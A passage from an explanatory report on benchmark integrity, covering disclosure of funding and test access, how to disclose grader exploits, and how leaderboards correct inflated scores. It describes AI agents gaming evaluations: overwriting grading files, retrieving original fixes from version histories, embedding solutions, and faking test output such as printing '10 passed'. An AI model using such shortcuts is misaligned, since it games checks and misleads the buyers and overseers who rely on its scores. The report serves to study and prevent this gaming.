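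Designers should publish their answer to each checklist question rather than a total score. Zhu and colleagues gave one point for each item on their 30-question checklist and averaged the points, but a single failure can ruin a test. In SWE-Lancer, which uses paid freelance programming jobs, agents could overwrite the files that graded them and score 100%. A designer could truthfully report passing 29 of the 30 checks for a benchmark with a flaw like that.

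### FrontierMath and its funder

A technically sound benchmark can still mislead people if they don't know who paid for it and who has seen the answers. In November 2024, the research institute Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a set of original, unpublished problems in advanced mathematics. Leading models solved less than 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%. Earlier versions of the FrontierMath paper had not mentioned OpenAI, but a revision dated the same day as the announcement acknowledged the company's support.

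In January 2025, a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained on the forum LessWrong that many contributors had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, replied that the institute had made a mistake. Its contract had prevented it from revealing OpenAI's funding or access to the problems until around o3's launch. Epoch then published a fuller statement, which said that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems and could see both the problems and their solutions. Epoch was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. OpenAI had also agreed verbally not to train on the material.

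None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a developer with the answers can do a lot without training on them, such as choosing between versions of a model by their scores or working on the kinds of mathematics that appear most often. Rivals could not do either of these things. Readers who saw the 25% score in December needed to know about this access to interpret it.

Holding back 50 solutions was a sensible response, though such a small set can reveal only large effects. If a model's true success rate is 25%, the difference between its scores on 250 open problems and 50 held-back ones has a standard deviation of about 6.7 points from chance alone, so a gap of less than about 13 points could easily be luck. Epoch also ran its own tests and in April 2025 measured the released version of o3 at about 10%. It suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, a stronger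 set-up or a different selection of problems. Any of these could produce a large gap between OpenAI's score and Epoch's without cheating, so readers need to know the test settings as well as the funding.

A benchmark can still be useful when a developer pays for it, and few other funders would have paid for hundreds of problems by professional mathematicians. But its designer should disclose at release who paid, who owns the test, who can see the questions and answers, and what those people have promised not to do with them. Gebru and colleagues' questions would have covered at least the funding. A disclosure form can't override a contract, so a designer has to refuse a secrecy clause before signing. Besiroglu said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors about the developer's involvement.

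### A "likely gaming" entry

Half a page would be enough to cover what most of these templates leave out. The Mend group might publish this with a corrected version of its test:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended skill | Repairing an unfamiliar fault in a Python program, given a description of the fault |
| Cheapest shortcut | Copying the original fix from the version history. This took one command and worked on all 500 bugs |
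| Check made | We deleted the histories. We then told a leading agent to pass 60 randomly chosen bugs without repairing them. It passed three, each time by recognising the inputs in our checks |
| Remaining risk | An agent of this strength could probably pass between 1% and 14% of the bugs this way, and a stronger agent could pass more. The fixes are still online, so run the test without internet access. We did not check whether models saw the fixes in training |

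The range reflects the size of the sample, since three out of 60 is 5% but could easily have been two or five by chance. Readers can use the range to work out how much a model might gain by using the shortcut. If 5% of the bugs are open to the shortcut, and a model could have repaired half of those without it, the shortcut adds at most 2.5 points to the model's score. At 14%, the maximum is 7 points. A hospital comparing two coding tools that are 2 points apart would know not to rely on the difference.

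The entry should also name the agent and the date, because the check will become outdated as agents improve. The entry gives operators a specific instruction and records what the designers knew when they released the test. If someone later finds another exploit, that record will help show whether the designers were careless.

Disclosing a weakness can put designers at a disadvantage. The Mend group admits to one, while a rival that never looked for weaknesses can publish documentation that lists none. Designers will be more willing to disclose weaknesses if everyone has to.

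### What is compulsory now

Almost none of this is currently compulsory. The firmest rules come from conferences, and they bind only people who want to publish there. In 2025 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, required authors who submitted new datasets to its datasets and benchmarks track to make the data available to reviewers and describe it in Croissant, a machine-readable metadata format. The organisers could reject a paper without review if it did not comply. Reuel and colleagues found that almost none of the benchmarks they assessed had included standard metadata. NeurIPS also requires authors to complete a checklist with questions on limitations and statistical uncertainty, though they may answer "no" to a question if they explain why. Accepted papers must include a statement of funding and competing interests.

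These rules would have required a disclosure like Epoch's if the first version of FrontierMath had been a NeurIPS paper, but Epoch released it as a preprint. The rules also don't require anyone to look for shortcuts. Sokol and colleagues point out that Croissant describes datasets but leaves out much of what a reader needs to know about an evaluation's method and scoring.

NIST's guidance is voluntary and mainly for people who run evaluations. Its draft *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, from January 2026, covers choosing, running and reporting benchmark tests, and CAISI's advice on cheating covers agents. Stanford HAI recommends that policymakers encourage companies and government bodies to be explicit about a benchmark's quality when they rely on it.

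The EU's AI Act places binding duties on the companies that provide models, not on evaluation designers. The provider of a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, and must conduct and document adversarial testing. Its technical documentation must describe the evaluation results, the metrics it used and how it identified limitations. These duties have applied since August 2025. A voluntary code of practice adds detail, including steps to keep test data out of training.

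For benchmark designers, the Act provides only that the Commission should encourage the development of benchmarks. European regulators may therefore rely on a test whose makers had no legal duty to disclose how easily a model can cheat on it. The law may still promote better documentation indirectly, because a provider that has to explain the limitations of its evaluations will find this easier with a well-documented benchmark and may choose one for that reason.

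### The cost to a small team

Reuel and colleagues warn that strict adherence to some of their criteria, such as involving experts in the field, could shut out researchers with less money and fewer connections. A team that used BetterBench and both agent checklists would also face 119 items before starting on a datasheet, although many overlap or would not apply. At ten minutes each, the items would take about 20 hours, which even the Mend group could manage.

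The work behind the answers, such as separating the grader from the agent, costs far more than writing them down. Recruiting experts to solve every task could use up a student's entire research budget. If conferences required all of this from everyone, the Mend group might give up.

But the items that matter most for gaming are among those that take the least time and money. A statement of funding and access takes an hour to write. Running an agent that does nothing costs very little, and attacking 60 bugs with a capable agent might take a day or two of someone's time plus model fees. A conference could reasonably require these items from every new benchmark and accept "not checked" for the rest until people start to rely on the scores. It could also run its own automated audit of the benchmarks it accepts, which would spare small teams the expense and be harder for a designer to fake.

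## How should a known exploit be disclosed?

A designer can document only the exploits known at release. Other people will find more later, and whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell and how much to say. Publishing an exploit lets readers discount inflated scores and maintainers repair the test. But it gives developers instructions for cheating, and a future model may learn them in training or look them up during a run.

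The danger of disclosing an exploit depends on how hard it is to find. An agent that can list the files in a folder can easily find Mend's version history without reading about it. A subtle fault in a grader's code is easier to keep secret, but probably not for long, since tools such as BenchJack can now find these faults automatically. If models are already using an exploit, hiding it mainly misleads the people who rely on the scores.

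A description of how an exploit was fixed can help agents get around the fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* explains how the center stopped agents from finding the original solutions in the version history. The center's software moves the history to a hidden folder, gives the agent a clean copy of the program, and restores the history only for grading. The explanation includes the folder's exact location, so an agent that had read it might know where to look. Keeping the history on a separate machine would avoid this problem.

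### The model from software security

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells its maintainers privately and gives them a deadline, often about 90 days. The finder publishes the details after the maintainers have written a fix and users have installed it, or at the deadline if the maintainers have done nothing. Since 1999 a public register called CVE has given known vulnerabilities their own identifiers, so everyone can tell which flaw a warning refers to.

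In 2025 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed extending this practice to AI systems, with a standard form for reporting flaws, legal protection for good-faith researchers, and a way to send each report to every company whose systems might be affected. The last proposal matters most for benchmarks, because an exploit in a popular test affects its maintainers, every operator with a copy, and every developer who trains on it. Legal protection matters less, because a researcher can usually attack a downloaded copy without touching anyone else's computer.

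Private notice and a deadline would work well for Mend. The group could fix its grader before a hundred developers heard about the fault, and the deadline would protect readers if the student who wrote the grader had left and nobody answered the emails.

### Where the comparison fails

MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, publishes a benchmark of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) argue in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* that disclosure works differently for benchmarks than in software security, because a benchmark makes public claims that compare systems, while a vulnerability report describes a single defect. They were writing about attacks on models, but the difference matters at least as much for attacks on graders.

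Most users are fairly safe from a software flaw while it stays secret, but when an exploit in a benchmark is kept secret, people go on choosing models from a ranking that may be wrong. Fixing a benchmark also does less than fixing software, because correcting the grader doesn't change the scores companies have already announced, whereas a corrected program protects users once they install it.

Maple and colleagues recommend publishing overall results and controlling access to the details. For their own benchmark, they divided the material like this:

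| Public | For authorised auditors and researchers |
|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade | Each model's results for each type of harm |
| Results for each type of harm, pooled across models | The exact attacks and the prompts they produced |
| The scoring rubric and the automatic judge's error rates | The judge's component models, prompts and thresholds |

They treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged it by the worst realistic harm. They also decided not to publish a model's result for a particular type of harm without a margin of error. They couldn't yet calculate a good one, because the judge made too many mistakes and each type of harm had only 24 starting prompts.

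The weak point in disclosing an exploit only to authorised people is deciding who counts as authorised. MLCommons consulted outside experts about what to publish, but Maple and colleagues mention only one review of the withheld attack code, by one of MLCommons's own member organisations. A critic of MLCommons would want a reviewer that MLCommons had not chosen.

The same division suggests publishing a warning about an exploit before publishing the method. As soon as the Mend group has confirmed a fault, it can say which version is affected and roughly how many points the fault could add, while keeping the method private until the repair is ready. Permanent secrecy is harder to justify for a grader exploit than for a jailbreak, because a maintainer can replace a grader in a few weeks, whereas a published jailbreak may work for years on an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded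 and nobody can recall.

### What developers and maintainers do now

Poolside, a company that makes coding models, handled such a discovery well in May 2026. Its *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that agents could cheat on all four agent benchmarks the company used, by reading leaked version histories or searching the web for solutions. Poolside removed the histories from its own copies of the benchmarks, sent the fixes to the maintainers, and ran its models only on the fixed versions. An AI judge and human reviewers then checked the runs and found no significant reward hacking.

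The comparison with rivals is less satisfactory. Poolside took its rivals' scores from published announcements and leaderboards so that its own set-up would not put them at a disadvantage. This was sensible, but some of the published scores may include points from leaks that Poolside had closed in its own tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, Poolside's larger model scored 49.2% and a model from Qwen scored 50.9%, but these figures don't show which model is better.

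In September 2025 OpenBlock Labs submitted a result to Terminal-Bench that seemed to put its agent, OB-1, in first place. According to Terminal-Bench's notice, *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025), the company had allowed 30 minutes for every task, although most tasks have a five-minute limit. The maintainers replaced the score with a footnote, clarified the rules and wrote a checklist for approving entries. They also said they believed the company had acted in good faith. OpenBlock reran the agent with the correct limits, and OB-1 was back in first place a day after the notice.

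A later leaderboard integrity update from Terminal-Bench names OB-1 again, this time because its software contained encrypted solutions. Another agent, Pilot, had uploaded the tests for each task, which its maker QuantFlow called an accident. The maintainers removed both entries and invited QuantFlow to resubmit. A third agent, from ForgeCode, had downloaded solutions from the internet and copied them into its instruction file, so the maintainers set its scores for those runs to zero.

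The maintainers then set general rules. If a developer alters the test or gives its agent information about particular tasks, they take down the whole entry. If a model finds a loophole by itself, it gets zero for that run. Developers must submit a full record of every passing run for an AI judge to read, and they can challenge its findings. The maintainers also promised to publish the judge so developers could check their entries before submitting them. Publishing the judge is fair to honest developers, but a dishonest one could use it to practise getting cheats past it.

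*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark from the data company Mercor with 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an electric aircraft. The paper discloses attempts to exploit the test in 38 of 2,912 runs by 14 AI models, or 1.3%. Language models read every run, and the researchers checked each counted case by hand. Eight of these attempts had earned some reward, so the researchers set those scores to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and no ranking changed.

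The released data list every attempt with its original score, along with 11 borderline cases that the researchers decided not to count, so readers who disagree can do their own count. In ten of the 38 runs, for example, a model returned stored copies of worked examples instead of building the requested part. Cole and colleagues call this the least clear-cut kind of attempt. Without those ten runs, the rate falls to 1.0%.

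Publishing this list of attempted exploits carried little risk because most of them had failed. The grader ran on a separate machine with its own copy of the checking code, and before release the researchers had told agents to attack every task, sometimes with access to the grader's code. A similar list for a benchmark with an exploitable grader would show readers how to cheat, so the maintainers should fix the grader before publishing it.

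### The missing register

In August 2026 a researcher at Prime Intellect, an AI company, said that no shared register of benchmark exploits existed. Anyone who wants to know how models have cheated on a particular test has to search papers, blog posts and the maintainers' bug reports. Zhong and colleagues had to collect eight published exploits for Terminal-Bench before they could test repairs against them.

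The lack of a register also wastes effort. Poolside, the Center for AI Safety and Cursor each closed leaks in its own copy of SWE-Bench Pro. The Center for AI Safety warns that the official copies may still be vulnerable and that its own fixes may be incomplete. An operator who downloads the official version may not know that anyone has found a problem. Scores from different repaired copies may also not be comparable.

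A useful entry could give the benchmark and version, the general type of flaw, the date of the report, the largest known effect on a score, and whether a repair exists. It could leave out the method until the maintainers had released the repair. Somebody would have to check new entries, because a developer with a poor score has a reason to report a flaw that doesn't exist.

### What happens to old scores

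Maintainers have several ways to deal with scores that an exploit may have inflated, and they often need more than one.

| Response | When it works best | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add a warning to the score | In the first days, before anyone knows the size of the effect | People who copied the score elsewhere won't see it |
| Count the affected runs as failures | When the maintainers have full records of the runs | The model might have passed some of them honestly |
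| Run the test again with the exploit closed | When the model is still available | It costs money, and chance changes the result a little |
| Remove the entry | When the developer cheated | Readers learn nothing about the model's real ability |
| Release a new version of the test | When many tasks need changes | Old and new scores aren't comparable |
| Retire the test | When repairs can't keep up with the flaws | Everyone loses a long-running measure of progress |

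Counting affected runs as failures can give a much lower score than rerunning the test with the exploit closed. In the Cursor study, Jain reports that Opus 4.8 Max scored 87.1% on SWE-bench Pro before Cursor closed the leaks. The model had retrieved 63% of its successful fixes, so counting those as failures would have left it with about 32%. With the leaks closed it scored 73.0%, so it could evidently have written most of those fixes itself. Maintainers also can't subtract a standard amount from every score, because Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%. Some of each drop may also come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

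For a buyer, the second run is the better guide to what a model can do. Giving a hacked run zero is still reasonable on a leaderboard, because it gives developers a reason to train models that don't cheat. A maintainer who can afford to produce both scores should publish both.

Corrections can also raise scores. In May, Terminal-Bench (2026) announced version 2.1, which repaired 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. The maintainers published a list of the changes and compared the same agents on both versions. Most did better on the new one, and the largest improvement was 12.1%, for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboards* shows separate rankings for different versions and marks the oldest as "legacy", so readers can find old results without mistaking them for current ones.

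Changing as little as possible at a time makes differences in scores easier to explain. Terminal-Bench 4.0 repaired tasks, adjusted the time and computing power available, and removed tasks that had become too easy. All three changes were probably improvements, but any of them can make a model's score on 4.0 differ from its score on 3.0.

Retiring a benchmark is the most drastic response. When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it gave up a measure that had become standard in announcements of new models. The old scores also remain in those announcements, so the benchmark's maintainers should explain clearly on its page why nobody should rely on those scores.

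### No leaderboard without an audit trail

Ganhotra proposes a simple rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail should accompany the score wherever it appears, and it should state:

- how people reviewed the tasks and what they removed;
- which details the tests require but the task descriptions leave out;
- what the designers did to limit leaks;
- how much uncertainty remains;
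- a second score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest.

OpenAI reports that the best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Outsiders can't work out how much of that rise was real unless the company publishes its audit verdicts on individual tasks.

A footnote about a known exploit cannot replace an audit trail. Ganhotra points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it marked the model's SWE-Bench Pro score with an asterisk and a note about evidence of memorisation. This was honest, but buyers couldn't tell from it whether memorisation might have added one point or twenty. Ganhotra would also require an audit trail for companies' private tests. In the same launch, OpenAI reported 73.1% on an internal coding test without saying what the test contained or how anyone had checked it.

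The trail on Ganhotra's list brings back the original dilemma. If the trail shows that a test accepts only a function with a particular name, a model that has read it can pass by using that name, so the maintainers should repair or remove the task before they publish the hidden requirement. The list also concentrates on faults in the benchmark, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal what a model did during its run. Terminal-Bench fills that gap by requiring developers to submit records of their passing runs. Without such records, nobody can tell which old passes a newly discovered exploit affects.

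### Keeping the test secret

Outsiders cannot publish an exploit for a test that an organisation keeps private. Truong, Wang and colleagues discuss the benefits and drawbacks of such privacy in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* The main benefit is protection against training on the questions. They cite an informal check in which GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and none of ten recent ones.

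A test for AI models is harder to keep secret than a test for people. A student who sits the SAT remembers only a few questions, but an operator who tests a commercial model usually has to send every question to the company that runs it, and the company could store them. Operators therefore need to replace secret questions regularly or get a reliable promise that nobody will keep them.

When a test is kept private, outsiders cannot check the questions, study the errors or confirm that no model was trained on it. This matters more when the evaluator has other business with the companies it ranks. Truong and colleagues give the example of Scale AI, which runs private leaderboards called SEAL and also sells training data to developers. That data could contain tasks similar to those in its tests, which would help its customers even if nobody intended it.

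Public tests can be corrected much faster. On 18 February 2026 OpenAI, with the investment firm Paradigm, released EVMBench, which tests whether agents can find flaws in smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain). Less than two weeks later, the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) published a review of the data, reporting at least four supposedly serious flaws that no attacker could exploit in practice. If the answers had been secret, an agent that correctly dismissed those four could have lost points without anyone outside knowing why.

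Truong and colleagues recommend that designers keep a test's questions and answers private but publish what it measures and the evidence that it works, as the makers of the SAT do. This division is awkward for exploits because Truong and colleagues count the rule for matching answers as private content, yet also want designers to publish their scoring criteria. Many of the worst exploits depend on exactly how the grader works. If its code is secret, independent researchers can't inspect it for faults, but a model may still find one by accident during a run.

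A designer could publish the grader's code with a set of practice tasks and keep the real tasks secret. MLCommons divides the prompts in its main safety benchmark into a public practice set and a private official one. Outsiders could attack the public grader and report what they found, and an independent auditor could check that the private tasks work the same way as the public ones. The designer would still have to remove version histories from the secret tasks.

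### From report to corrected leaderboard

Suppose the corrected version of Mend, Mend 2, has a new fault. Its grader judges whether a repair works from the text the program prints while the ten checks run. A program can therefore pass by printing "10 passed" and stopping before the first check.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | A student at another university privately sends the group a working example |
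| 1 | The group reproduces it and pauses new entries. A notice on the leaderboard says that a grading fault may have inflated scores on Mend 2, and promises full details by day 30 |
| 3 | The group searches its records of every passing run. It finds 45 false passes, by two models, and adds a warning to their scores. It also tells the operators who have their own copies |
| 9 | A new grader collects the results where the tested program can't change them. All 500 original fixes pass, and so do correct repairs by programmers who saw only the descriptions. An agent with the new grader's code tries to cheat on 60 random bugs and fails on all of them |
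| 10–20 | The group runs the leading models again |
| 21 | The group releases Mend 2.1 with a corrected leaderboard, an explanation of the exploit, a list of the false passes and credit to the student. The old leaderboard stays online with a warning |

The 60 failed attacks are good evidence that the grader is safe, but not proof. If this agent could still exploit 5% of the bugs, a sample of 60 would have about a 5% chance of including none of them.

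The three leading models' scores change as follows:

| Model | Original score | False passes | False passes counted as failures | Score on Mend 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 40 | 52.0% | 57.0% |
| B | 58.0% | 0 | 58.0% | 58.2% |
| C | 54.0% | 5 | 53.0% | 53.8% |

Model B takes first place from A under either correction. A falls to third if the group counts false passes as failures, but only to second if it uses the new runs. The group should rank the models by the new runs and show the number of false passes beside each score. It should also say that A and B are too close to separate, since chance could easily produce a gap of 1.2 points on 500 bugs. If a developer has withdrawn a model and nobody can rerun it, the group can keep the score that counts false passes as failures and add a label explaining this.

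If the group hadn't answered within a week, the student could reasonably have published only the warning and kept the method private until day 30. Buyers would have known to distrust the ranking, and the group would still have had three weeks to repair the grader.
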